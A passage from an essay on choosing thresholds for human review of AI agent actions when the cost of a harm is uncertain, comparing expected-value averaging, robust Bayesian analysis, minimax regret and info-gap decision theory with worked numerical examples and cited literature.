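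Review gates can waste effort in a similar way. Suppose two teams run agents that can do the same kind of harm, but the first team reviews actions with a risk above 1% and the second reviews those with a risk above 0.01%. The second team's reviewers spend time on actions with a risk of just over 0.01%, while the first team's gate lets through actions with a risk of almost 1%. Moving a review from the second team to the first would prevent nearly a hundred times as much harm with the same number of reviews, whatever the cost of the harm. Using the same ratio for both gates removes this waste. The argument shows that the company should use one ratio throughout, but not that the ratio should be the average.

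Sims also points out that people who never state a prior may follow procedures that imply one they would reject if they saw it. A company that settles on a threshold of 0.5% is acting as if a harm costs $200 on average. If the cost can only be $100 or $10,000, that average implies about a 1% chance that it is $10,000. The cautious colleague would be unlikely to accept that, and the other colleague might not either.

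### Which cost is uncertain

Suppose the ratio could be anything from 100 to 10,000, with probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Whether to use the geometric mean of 1,000, which looks like the natural middle, depends on where the uncertainty comes from.

If the company knows what a review costs but not what a harm costs, it needs E[H]/c, which is the ordinary average of k:

(10,000 − 100)/ln 100 = 2,150.

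If it knows what a harm costs but not what a review costs, it needs H/E[c]. This is the harmonic mean of k, the reciprocal of the average of 1/k:

ln 100/(1/100 − 1/10,000) = 465.

| Uncertain quantity | Ratio to use | Threshold | Review rate in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a harm | 2,150 | 0.047% | 56% |
| Both, to the same degree | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Cost of a review | 465 | 0.22% | 44% |

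The two colleagues' ratios of 100 and 10,000 give a wider gap. If they disagree about the cost of the harm, the average ratio is 5,050. If they agree that a harm costs $1,000 but think a review costs either $10 or $0.10, the average review costs $5.05, so the ratio is 198, about 25 times lower.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate a treatment's cost per unit of health gained and both the cost and the gain are uncertain. They can average the possible ratios or divide the average cost by the average effect. *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) shows that the second method follows from the foundations of cost-effectiveness analysis, while the first is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices. The safe procedure for a review gate is likewise to average the harm and the review cost separately, then divide.

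Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, explains how the error arises. In the two envelopes puzzle, one envelope holds twice as much money as the other. A person who picks one can reason that the other is equally likely to hold half as much or twice as much. That averages to 1.25 times the amount in hand, so switching always seems better. The mistake is to use the amount in hand as a unit when its size differs between the two cases. A "review cost" has the same problem as a unit if nobody knows what a review costs. Measuring everything in dollars avoids the mistake.

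For most companies the cost of harm is the more uncertain of the two, so the ordinary average, 2,150, is closer to the right figure than 1,000 or 465.

### What it would be worth to know the ratio

A company could also spend money to find out what a harm costs. Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War* credits Ronald Howard of Stanford with inventing the theory of information value in 1966. The theory measures the value of reducing uncertainty by the expected gain from the better decisions that follow.

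For the running example the calculation is short. Perfect knowledge of k would reduce the regret to zero, so it is worth the expected regret without it. When only the harm is uncertain, averaging the regret formula over k gives A(tE[k] − 1 − E[ln k] − ln t). At the best threshold, t = 1/E[k], the first two terms cancel and leave

A(ln E[k] − E[ln k]).

Since E[ln k] is the logarithm of the geometric mean, this equals A ln(2,150/1,000), or 0.055 review costs per action. Over a million actions, that saves the cost of about 55,000 reviews, or $55,000 at $1 each, which is about 9% of the expected cost of running the agent with the best threshold. A real study would save less, because it would leave some uncertainty. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a year, even perfect knowledge would save only $550 a year.

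A company that averaged the wrong quantity, and so used 465 when the harm was the uncertain part, would lose a further 0.15 review costs per action. That is nearly three times what it would save by knowing the ratio k exactly.

The value of information depends on what people believe about the ratio and on how the agent's risks are spread. If they believe the ratio is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000, the value rises to 0.117 review costs per action. It is zero for the agent with two clusters of risk, because that agent's review rate is the same at either ratio.

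### When people share no prior

All of these results assume agreed probabilities, which the colleagues may not have. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys a large literature on beliefs that no single prior can express. Philosophers disagree about whether such beliefs are rational. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) uses a Dutch book argument with sequential bets to conclude that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities, even if their evidence is vague. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) replies that a person with inexact probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Even if Elga is right, the result helps the company only a little, because each colleague could have exact probabilities and still disagree with the other.

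If all ratios are treated as equally likely, the average depends on the scale used. Studies of classifiers often replace the ratio of two error costs with a proportion between 0 and 1, and *Technical Note* (2011), on measuring classifiers' performance across different costs, gives that proportion a uniform distribution. This may be harmless for comparing classifiers, but it would be a strange belief about agents, since it gives ratios above 99 a probability of only 1%. The scale still matters when the range is restricted to ratios between 100 and 10,000. If the harm is the uncertain part, a uniform distribution over the ratio gives an average of 5,050, one over its logarithm gives 2,150 and one over the threshold gives 465, and any of the three could pass for a neutral starting point.

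Robust Bayesian analysis deals with this by working out the answer for many priors instead of one. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines it as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. The analyst chooses a class of priors that covers the reasonable opinions and reports the range of answers. According to Bose's *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, the analysis is robust if the range is small, and nobody then needs to settle on one prior.

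For the two colleagues, a prior is just the probability that a harm costs $10,000 and not $100.

| Probability that a harm costs $10,000 | Average cost of a harm | Threshold | Review rate in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1% | $199 | 0.50% | 38% |
| 10% | $1,090 | 0.092% | 51% |
| 50% | $5,050 | 0.020% | 62% |
| 90% | $9,010 | 0.011% | 66% |
| 100% | $10,000 | 0.01% | 67% |

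The colleagues can narrow the dispute by agreeing on very little. If both accept that the probability is between 10% and 90%, the review rate lies between 51% and 66%, compared with 33% to 67% if each insists on one figure. The disagreement about the ratio shrinks from a factor of 100 to about eight. Most of the change comes from the first colleague, who has to admit only a one in ten chance of being wrong. Sims remarks that economists hesitate to put probabilities on publicly disputed questions and tend to state their own views dogmatically instead. If the colleagues' figures are dogmatic in this way, asking each for a probability may settle much of the argument.

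The company can also keep the class of priors small by using it only for quantities that its data cannot settle. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) does this for economic policy. It uses one prior for the quantities that the data can identify and considers every prior consistent with the model's restrictions for the rest. A company could likewise use one distribution for the risks and review times in its logs, and a class of priors for the cost of a harm.

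A range of answers still leaves a threshold to be chosen. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes rules that judge each option by its worst expected loss over a class of priors. Such a rule is the ordinary Bayesian one when the class contains a single prior, and the worst-case rule that Sims criticises when it contains every possible prior. For the colleagues who accept 10% to 90%, judging by worst expected loss gives a ratio of 9,010, because a higher cost of harm raises the expected loss of every threshold, so the worst prior is always the most pessimistic one. Judging thresholds by their worst expected regret gives a lower ratio. As *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) points out, even people who agree on the priors and the use of expected regret can choose between several robust criteria, which generally give different answers. Robust Bayesian analysis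 is therefore most useful when the range is narrow.

### When rare disasters set the average

The average is also sensitive to harms that nobody has seen. Suppose beliefs about the cost of a harm follow a lognormal distribution with a spread of a factor of ten, which means there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the true cost is within a factor of ten of the median. The average is then 14 times the median. Costs more than a hundred times the median have only a 2.3% probability but contribute 62% of the average. If the median ratio is 1,000, the company should act as if it were about 14,000, which raises the review rate in the running example from 50% to 69%.

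Weitzman (2009) makes a stronger version of this objection in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. He argues that experience alone cannot tell us the probabilities of extreme disasters precisely enough to keep the expected value of an extra unit of consumption finite. He gets a finite answer by assuming a value for avoiding the end of civilisation, and his analysis then depends critically on that value.

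The same difficulty can arise on a smaller scale with an agent. Suppose each harm costs at least $100 and the share of harms costing more than x is roughly proportional to 1/√x, up to some largest possible harm. The average is then the square root of $100 times that maximum. With a maximum of $10 million, the average is about $31,600, and with a maximum of $1 billion it is about $316,000. In the running example, with reviews at $1, the review rate is 75% with the lower maximum and 92% with the higher one. The company's records may be too short to include the rare disasters that distinguish the two cases, so they may not help it choose between them.

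Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that the choice of distribution matters but argues that Weitzman's result holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. A lognormal distribution, for example, is fat-tailed by Weitzman's definition but has a finite average. *Testing the dismal theorem* estimates the tail index, which measures how quickly the probability of extreme values falls, for estimates of the damage done by carbon emissions. Two of three climate-economy models did not support Weitzman's theorem. The third supported it at low discount rates and with most estimators, and a meta-analysis of published estimates gave the theorem qualified support.

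Companies can cap some harms in advance, which climate policy cannot do. If an agent can pay out at most $500 in total and can edit only files that have a backup, its worst possible financial and data losses are known. This makes the average lower and much easier to estimate. Such caps do little to limit the harm from leaks of private data, which depends on what other people do with the data. For those harms, the average still depends partly on an assumption about the worst case, and a company that uses it should report how the threshold changes with that assumption.

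### When the disagreement is about values

The colleagues might agree on every fact and still put different prices on a harm. Suppose an agent leaks one customer's address. Both colleagues know what will follow, but one would spend at most $100 of the company's money to prevent it and the other $10,000. There is no unknown cost to estimate here, so the "probability" of each figure is a weight on that person's opinion.

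This also removes the rule for choosing between the averages. When the uncertainty is factual, the company can ask whether the harm or the review is the uncertain part. If the colleagues treat a dollar of reviewer time as the fixed unit, the average leak is worth 5,050 reviews. If they treat the leak as the fixed unit, one of them thinks a review costs a hundredth of a leak and the other a ten-thousandth. The average review then costs 0.505% of a leak, so a leak is worth 198 reviews. Shiller describes an argument by Brian Tomasik that different moral theories share no common unit, so nobody can average their numbers. Shiller thinks averaging is possible if the theories are not too different and are properly calibrated. Two employees of one company may well meet that condition, because they spend from the same budget and a dollar buys the same things for both, though people who disagree about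 whether privacy can have a price at all may not.

Even with dollars as the common unit, equal weights favor the second colleague. By the first colleague's values, using the average of $5,050 costs $213 more per 1,000 actions than using the threshold that is best for that colleague. By the second colleague's values, it costs only $21 more. Equal weights also let a colleague pull the average toward their own view by exaggerating. If the second colleague claimed that a leak was worth $1 million, the average would rise to about $500,000, and the review rate in the running example would rise from 62% to 95%.

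Robust analysis can help without combining the two valuations. *Asymptotic global robustness in bayesian decision theory* varies the loss function, which records how bad each outcome is, and keeps the probabilities fixed. The measures it considers include the range of best decisions and the largest regret from using one loss function when another is right. For the colleagues, the best review rates are the 33% and 67% found earlier, and the regrets are $262 and more than $6,800 per 1,000 actions. Whoever has to decide can use these figures to see what each choice would cost by the other person's standards, but the figures don't settle whose values the company should adopt.

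## The view that the largest regret should be kept small

To average the costs, the two colleagues need a probability for each figure or a weight for each person's values, and they may not agree on either. They can more easily agree that a harm costs between $100 and $10,000, and minimax regret requires only such a range. For each threshold, the company works out the largest regret it could have at any cost in the range, then picks the threshold whose largest regret is smallest.

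The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951), adapting an earlier rule of Abraham Wald's that was based on total cost instead of regret. The economist Charles Manski has defended Savage's rule for public policy. He argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) that planners often have no credible way to assign probabilities to the possibilities they face, and can then look for a choice that works fairly well in all of them. He describes the minimax-regret choice in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) as "uniformly nearest to optimal".

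Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, report that Britain's National Grid uses the rule of keeping the largest regret small, under the name "least worst regret", to decide each year which network projects to start. They think the rule appeals partly because public decisions can make or lose a lot of money for individual firms, and a clear-cut procedure without probabilities leaves less room for suspicions of favouritism.

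### Where the two regrets meet

The regret of a fixed threshold is the gap between its cost per action and the cost of the best threshold for the ratio k. As k rises, the cost of the fixed threshold rises in a straight line. The cost of the best threshold rises more and more slowly, because the company responds to a higher ratio with more review. The regret is therefore always largest at one end of the range of k, and only the two ends need to be compared. Lowering the threshold within the range raises the regret at the lowest ratio and reduces it at the highest, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal.

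For the running example, the regret is A(kt − 1 − ln kt). Let the range run from k₁ to k₂. Setting the regrets at the two ends equal gives k₁t − ln k₁ = k₂t − ln k₂, and therefore

t = ln(k₂/k₁)/(k₂ − k₁).

The ratio to act on is 1/t, the logarithmic mean of k₁ and k₂. When k₁ is 100 and k₂ is 10,000, this ratio is 9,900/4.605, or 2,150. The threshold t is then 0.047%, and people review 55.5% of actions.

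| Ratio used | Review rate | Regret if 100 is true | Regret if 10,000 is true | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2,150 | 55.5% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 5,050 | 62% | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 67% | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |

If a review costs $1, assuming a ratio of 2,150 wastes $153 per 1,000 actions at either end of the range and less in between, for example $17 if the true ratio is 1,000. The $153 adds 38% to the lowest achievable cost if a harm costs $100, and 21% if a harm costs $10,000. But the company knows that it cannot waste more than $153, whereas the threshold that suits a $100 harm could waste more than $6,800.

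Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, suggests that minimax regret is acceptable in roughly this situation, where its largest regret is small compared with the losses that other serious options might bring. A rule that minimised the largest total cost would use the most pessimistic figure, 10,000. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios, three options and costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the total-cost rule and 0.329 under minimax regret.

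### How the answer varies with the agent

The same condition can be written for any smooth distribution of risk. Let M(t) be the expected number of misses per action at threshold t. When k rises slightly, the cost of the best threshold rises at the rate M(1/k), because a tiny adjustment of the threshold itself makes almost no difference. The regrets at the two ends are therefore equal when

M(t) = the average of M(1/k), with k spread evenly from k₁ to k₂.

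In the running example, misses grow in proportion to the threshold t, so t is the average of 1/k, and the ratio to act on is again 2,150. If risk is uniform from 0 to 1, misses grow with the square of the threshold, so t² is the average of 1/k². That average is 1/(k₁k₂), so the ratio to act on is the geometric mean of k₁ and k₂, which is 1,000.

| Distribution of risk | Ratio to act on | Review rate | Largest regret |
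|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.004 |
| Running example | 2,150 | 55.5% | 0.15 |
| Lognormal | 2,740 | 29% | 0.22 |
| Power-law tail, exponent ½ | 3,025 | 5.5% | 0.04 |
| Two clusters | Any in the range | 5% | 0 |
| Every action at 0.1% | None; review 10 in 11 at random | 91% | 0.82 |

The range covers a factor of 100, but the answers for the four smooth distributions differ by at most about a factor of three. The company doesn't need to know its agent's risks very precisely to get close to the right ratio.

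When every action has a risk of 0.1%, no threshold makes the regrets equal. The largest regret is 0.90 if the company reviews everything and 9.0 if it reviews nothing. Reviewing each action with a probability of 10/11 lowers the largest regret to 0.82. Manski derives the same formula for a planner who can give one treatment to part of a population and another to the rest. Savage points out that someone who averages costs never has a reason to randomise like this, because the expected cost of a mixture is an average of the expected costs of its parts and so can't be lower than all of them.

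### When the cost of a review is the uncertain part

So far the review has cost $1 and only the cost of the harm has been in dispute. In the earlier case, the colleagues agree that a harm costs $1,000 but put a review at either $10 or $0.10, which gives the same two ratios. With the threshold for a ratio of 2,150, the regret is still 0.15 review costs at both ratios, but that is $1.53 per action if a review costs $10 and about 1.5 cents if it costs $0.10.

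The colleagues should make the regrets equal in dollars, or equivalently in units of harm, since they agree on what a harm costs. Let r = 1/k be the cost of a review as a fraction of a harm. The regret in units of harm is then

A(t − r + r ln(r/t)).

Setting the regret equal for r = 0.01 and r = 0.0001 gives a threshold of 0.39%, or a ratio of about 260. At that threshold, people review 40% of actions, and the largest regret is 25 cents per action instead of $1.53. As with averaging, the result depends on which cost is uncertain, and getting this wrong changes the ratio by a factor of eight.

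### Uncertain costs in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers met the same problem when they trained classifiers without knowing the exact cost of each mistake. In *Learning with cost intervals*, Liu and Zhou (2010) observed that users may know only that one type of mistake is much worse than another. Their method sets the cost of the lesser mistake at 1 and lets the cost of the worse one lie anywhere in an interval. It mainly minimises the total cost when the worse mistake's cost is at the top of the interval, and secondarily the total cost when it is at the midpoint.

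Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, objected to setting one cost at 1. If both costs vary from case to case, this rescales each case by a different factor, so the totals are no longer comparable. The colleagues would make this mistake if they measured regret in number of reviews while disagreeing about the price of a review. Wang and Tang took a finite list of cost matrices and looked for the classifier that minimized the largest total cost over the list.

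They proved that this classifier is either the best one for a single matrix or the minimax one for some pair of matrices. To do so, they plotted each classifier by its two error rates and kept only those that no other classifier beats on both. If these form a convex curve, the total cost under any one matrix falls and then rises along it. The maximum of several such cost curves is therefore lowest either at the bottom of one curve or where two cross. In the running example, the review threshold is where the regret curves for 100 and 10,000 cross.

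Wang and Tang tested the result on ten public datasets, using lists of 3 to 20 matrices with entries drawn at random between 0 and 10. A search over single matrices and pairs had the lowest total cost in almost every comparison and was never significantly worse than the alternatives. With 20 matrices and a mushroom dataset, its cost on test data averaged 2,040, against 4,269 for a search over single matrices only. A method that handled all the matrices at once averaged 6,114, which Wang and Tang attribute to their implementation. They describe the experiments as preliminary.

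The theorem applies to review gates better than the rule does. Wang and Tang minimise total cost rather than regret, so they first discard any cost matrix if another matrix's costs are all at least as high. If only the cost of harm is uncertain, this leaves the matrix with the highest cost of harm, and a company that followed them would act as if harm cost 10,000.

### The endpoints decide the answer

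Minimax regret avoids disputes over how likely each cost of harm is, but people can still disagree about the lowest and highest costs to consider. The table shows how the amount of human review in the running example depends on those two values.

| Range of ratios | Ratio to act on | Review rate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 390 | 43% | 0.04 |
| 100 to 10,000 | 2,150 | 55.5% | 0.15 |
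| 10 to 10,000 | 1,450 | 53% | 0.29 |
| 100 to 100,000 | 14,500 | 69% | 0.29 |
| 100 to 1,000,000 | 108,600 | 84% | 0.43 |

The top of the range affects the answer far more than the bottom does. Raising the highest ratio tenfold multiplies the answer by almost seven, while lowering the lowest ratio tenfold reduces it by only a third. But the company's records contain the least information about the top of the range.

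Anderson and Zachary make this their main criticism. They prove that if a decision consists of n numbers and the shape of the costs meets some conditions, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice. A review threshold is one number, so two ratios determine it. The company could study fifty ratios between 100 and 10,000 and still get 2,150, even if everyone thought the true ratio was almost certainly close to 300. In their view, planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

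Manski accepts that the list of possibilities is subjective but denies that it is arbitrary, because planners should build it from data and plausible theory. He also shows how several weak sources can combine into a narrow range. In his example, three doctors' records put a patient's chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. A company could combine bounds from its incident records, an insurer's quote and its contracts in the same way, if they all concern the same kind of harm. This helps only if some source provides a credible upper limit, as a spending cap does for financial losses.

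Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise in which planners name a core scenario and require only that each extreme scenario be no more likely than it. Suppose the colleagues make 1,000 the core ratio and keep 100 and 10,000 as the extremes. Minimising the worst expected regret over all the probabilities that meet this condition gives a ratio of about 2,740. This method uses some of what the colleagues believe, but the answer is still closer to 2,150 than to their core ratio and still depends on the extremes.

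### The probabilities the rule implies

A company that acts on $2,150 behaves like one that averages the costs of $100 and $10,000, with a probability of about 21% on the higher figure. It also behaves exactly like one that spreads its belief about the cost of a harm evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in the earlier calculation of the average. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a simpler case, in which a planner knows the value of an existing policy but has only a range for a proposed one. The minimax-regret choice is the one a Bayesian would make if their average for the proposed policy were the midpoint of the range.

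For the review gate, the implied probability depends on the agent, which is hard to defend because the evidence about the cost of a harm does not. The ratio for the agent with uniform risks is 1,000, as if the higher figure had a probability of 9%. If the company owned both agents and set each threshold separately, it would apply different ratios to the same harm and waste some of its reviews, like the two teams with different thresholds.

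Anderson and Zachary find this problem in their work on projects. In one example, a project costs 3 in one scenario, and leaving it out costs 4 in the other. Judged alone, the project should go ahead, because the largest regret is 3 with it and 4 without it. If there are two such projects, the rule favors doing both when they are judged separately, but only one when they are judged together, because the largest regret is 6 for both, 8 for neither and 4 for one. A company can avoid this problem by applying the rule once, to the total cost of all its agents. If the two agents above take equal numbers of actions, this gives both gates a ratio of just over 2,100. The agent from the running example has the most influence on that ratio because much more is at stake in setting its threshold.

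Savage objected that minimax regret can also ignore what people know. In his 1954 book, he considers an even-money bet that petrol engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. The rule recommends tossing a coin to decide whether to take the bet, although Savage expected his readers to think that betting against obsolescence was a very sound investment.

He gives another example in which the rule does worse in most cases to do slightly better in the worst one. To estimate a coin's bias from 100,000 tosses, most people would use the observed share of heads. The minimax estimate reduces the largest expected squared error by only about 0.6%, and it does worse whenever the coin's chance of heads is more than about 0.04 from one half. The running example doesn't have this problem. Acting on a ratio of 2,150 instead of 1,000 adds at most 0.05 to the regret anywhere in the range, and it cuts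 the largest regret from 0.48 to 0.15.

### Options that nobody chooses

Regret compares each option with the best one available, so adding an option can change the regret of all the others. In the table, A's largest regret is smaller than B's before C is added and larger afterwards.

| Option | Cost at low k | Cost at high k | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
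| A | 2 | 20 | 7 | 12 |
| B | 10 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 30 | 8 | – | 28 |

C is a poor choice, but including it lowers the best possible cost at high k from 13 to 8. This adds 5 to the regret of both A and B at high k, which is enough to make B's largest regret the smallest of the three.

This can't happen if the company is only choosing among thresholds, because the best threshold for every ratio between 100 and 10,000 is already among the options, and adding another never lowers the best possible cost. A different kind of option can lower it. Suppose a contractor offers to do the agent's whole job safely for $650 per 1,000 actions, and the company must use either the contractor or the agent. If a harm costs $10,000, the contractor is cheaper than the best gate, which costs $738. If a harm costs $100, the contractor costs $244 more than the best gate. The best threshold now has a largest regret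 of $174, which is less than $244, so the company declines the offer. But to get the regret that low, it has to act on a ratio of about 2,900 instead of 2,150 and review 58% of actions instead of 55.5%.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954, and Manski quotes him as calling it "very serious". Savage compares the behaviour to telling a butcher that, since there are geese, one will have duck instead of chicken. Anderson and Zachary worry that people could exploit this behaviour. They prove that if an option has strictly the lowest cost in some scenario, adding a suitable alternative can make it win. They also prove that a rule based on regret avoids the problem only if it amounts to minimising expected cost with some set of probabilities.

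Defenders reply that the problem is limited. The economist Jörg Stoye derives minimax regret from a set of axioms. Under one of them, a new option that goes unchosen must not change the choice if, in every scenario, some existing option is at least as good. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that this rules out the decoy effect, in which shoppers switch to a product because a clearly inferior version of it appears beside it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* keeps the axiom in a new version of minimax regret, designed so that plans made before seeing data remain right afterwards. The axiom still allows the contractor's offer to change the choice, because the offer would be the best option if a harm cost $10,000.

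Manski concludes that breaking the axiom is not a good enough reason to reject the rule. He argues that when minimax regret picks out a single option, no other option is at least as good in every possible case, so the company is never certain to be wasting money. His argument deals with the charge of waste but not the worry about manipulation, so a company that uses the rule should fix its list of serious options before it calculates any regrets. Savage defended the rule more modestly, saying that nobody claimed it found the best option, only that it was a useful rule of thumb where people could not say what was best. In his 1971 preface to the second edition, he counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

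### A compromise between colleagues

Savage also proposed a use for the rule that fits the two colleagues well. In it, a group such as a jury has to act together, and its members want the same things but disagree about the facts. Each member works out how much each decision would lose compared with the one they think best, and the group picks the decision whose largest loss to any member is smallest. It is less strange for a group to change its choice when a new option appears. Savage's example is a banquet committee that is about to agree on chicken but might well compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available.

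For the colleagues, the answer is again 2,150. By either colleague's figures, this compromise wastes $153 per 1,000 actions. The equal-weight average wastes $213 by one colleague's figures and $21 by the other's. Savage thought equal losses might make a decision easier to accept because they look fair.

Savage also called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic", because it ignores how many people hold each opinion. If nine people put the harm at $100 and one puts it at $10,000, the answer is still 2,150. He suggested that a more democratic rule might minimise the average loss over the members, which here gives a ratio of 1,090.

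As with the equal-weight average, members can gain by misstating their views. If the second colleague claimed that a harm costs $1 million, the ratio would rise to 108,600 and the review rate to 84%, compared with 95% under the average. Minimax regret is somewhat harder to manipulate than the average, but members can push the review rate up much more easily than down. If the first colleague understated the cost by the same factor, claiming that a harm costs $1, the ratio would fall to just under 1,100 and the review rate would drop by five percentage points, to 51%.

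## The view that a cost limit should hold over the widest range of ratios

To use minimax regret, the two colleagues have to name the highest cost a harm could have. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap decision theory, which does not need this figure. The company decides how much it is willing to pay per action, then chooses the threshold that keeps the cost within that limit over the widest range of ratios.

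Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* traces the theory to work on the reliability of mechanical systems. An engineer may not know the exact load on a beam but can work out how wrong the estimate would have to be before the beam failed. Ben-Haim likewise asks, for decisions in general, how far the data and models can err before the result stops being adequate. The economist Herbert Simon called seeking an adequate result rather than the best one "satisficing".

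### A cost model, a guess and a requirement

An info-gap analysis has three parts. The cost model gives the cost of each threshold at each ratio. The uncertainty model is a best guess at the ratio, with a range around it that can widen indefinitely. It doesn't require anyone to judge how likely the range is to contain the true ratio. The performance requirement is the highest cost the company will accept.

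The robustness of a threshold is the size of the largest range of ratios over which it always meets the requirement. Ben-Haim also defines opportuneness, the size of the smallest range with at least one ratio at which the cost would fall to a better level that the company hopes for. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011) applies both measures to polluted sites, where the requirement is commonly a regulator's maximum concentration and the hoped-for level may be lower.

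Suppose the company's best guess at the ratio is 1,000, its limit is 0.6 review costs per action, and it considers a threshold of 0.1% for the agent in the running example. If the guess is right, reviews cost 0.5 per action and misses cost 0.07, which is within the limit. The total reaches 0.6 when the ratio is about 1,380, so the robustness of this threshold is 38% of the guess. If the company hopes for a total of 0.55, the ratio must be about 690 or lower, so the opportuneness is 31% of the guess.

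### The most robust threshold

In units of one review's cost, the earlier formula for the cost per action at threshold t is

kM(t) + R(t),

where M(t) is again the expected number of misses per action and R(t) the review rate. If the limit is B, the threshold meets it for every ratio up to

(B − R(t))/M(t).

The table gives this highest tolerable ratio for five thresholds in the running example. A dash means the reviews alone cost more than the limit.

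| Threshold | Review rate | Limit of 0.5 | Limit of 0.6 | Limit of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 230 | 370 | 510 |
| 0.27% | 43% | 370 | 880 | 1,390 |
| 0.068% | 53% | – | 1,470 | 3,500 |
| 0.017% | 63% | – | – | 5,860 |
| 0.01% | 67% | – | – | 4,650 |

More review makes the gate more robust up to a point. Each extra review prevents some harm but uses up part of the limit, and eventually too little is left to cover the remaining harms.

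Let K be the highest ratio at which any threshold meets the limit. At that ratio the cost-minimising threshold, 1/K, costs exactly B, because if it cost less, it would still meet the limit at a slightly higher ratio. Its cost falls as the ratio falls, so it also meets the limit at every ratio below K. If only one threshold is best at K, any other threshold costs more than B there, so it already exceeds the limit at some lower ratio. The threshold 1/K therefore meets the limit over the widest range of ratios, and the company should act as if the ratio were K.

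This proof does not depend on the best guess. A threshold's robustness is the distance from the guess to the highest ratio it tolerates, so a different guess changes the distance for every threshold but not their order. The guess affects only how safe the company feels. With a limit of 0.6, if the company guesses 300, the true ratio could be almost five times as high before the cost exceeds the limit. If it guesses 1,000, its margin is 47%, and if it guesses 5,000, no threshold meets the limit at that ratio.

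In the running example, the best threshold for a ratio k costs about A(1 + ln k), with A = 0.0724 as before. Setting this equal to B gives

K ≈ e^(B/A − 1).

Limits of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 therefore mean acting as if the ratio were about 370, 1,470 and 5,860, with review rates of 43%, 53% and 63%. Each increase of 0.1 in the limit multiplies the ratio by about four. Choosing a cost limit for this agent is almost the same as choosing a review rate, because the review rate is always about seven points below the limit. The gap comes from misses, which add 0.07 per action to the cost at the highest tolerable ratio.

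Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, prove a general version of the result. If the worst-case cost of every option rises steadily as the range grows, the info-gap choice is the option with the lowest worst-case cost over the largest range for which any option can meet the limit. The result does not carry over to every method that aims for "good enough". A related rule accepts only options that meet a target when there is no error, then picks the one whose worst-case cost grows most slowly as the error grows. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) gives a counterexample with three options, whose worst-case costs are 2γ, 1 + γ and about 0.5 + 1.77γ for an error of size γ. If the target lies between 0.5 and 1, the rule picks the third option, even though at every error size one of the other two has a lower worst-case cost.

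### When the cost of a review is uncertain too

If both costs are uncertain, the best guess determines the threshold. Suppose the colleagues guess that a review costs $1 and a harm $1,000, and allow for both figures being wrong by the same factor. In the worst case, both costs are higher than guessed by that factor, and so is the total. The threshold that keeps the total within the limit for the largest factor is therefore the one with the lowest total cost at the guessed figures, which is 0.1%. A higher limit lets the company tolerate a larger error but doesn't change the threshold.

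If the colleagues agree that a harm costs $1,000 and only the cost of a review is uncertain, the worst case is an expensive review, so the method leads to fewer reviews. With a limit of $1 per action, the company should act as if a review cost $1.90, which gives a ratio of about 530 and a review rate of 45%. Raising the limit to $2 lowers the review rate to 39%, which might surprise a company that raised it to spend more on safety. As with averaging and minimax regret, the company has to know which cost is uncertain before it applies the rule.

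### Whether a limit is easier to agree on

When only the cost of harm is uncertain, the colleagues have to agree on a cost limit instead of the ratio. This may be easier, because a company often knows what its agent's work is worth. If the agent saves 60 cents per action compared with a person, it pays for itself only while reviews and harms together cost less than that. Both colleagues can accept this figure without agreeing on the price of a leaked address. Under the analysis, the agent can then be worth running as long as a harm costs less than about $1,470. As with Lijo's break-even figure for checking drafts, they now face the simpler question of whether a harm costs more or less than a stated amount.

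The two colleagues would answer this question differently here. The second thinks a harm costs $10,000, in which case even the best gate costs 74 cents per action, and would want to switch the agent off or raise the limit. The first thinks a harm costs $100 and knows that the best gate would then cost 41 cents. If they bargain over a limit between 41 and 74 cents, they still have the same disagreement, because those limits correspond to ratios of 100 and 10,000 and to review rates of 33% and 67%. They may seem close to agreement only because the two limits differ by less than a factor of two. Either colleague could also start with the review rate they want and calculate the limit that produces it.

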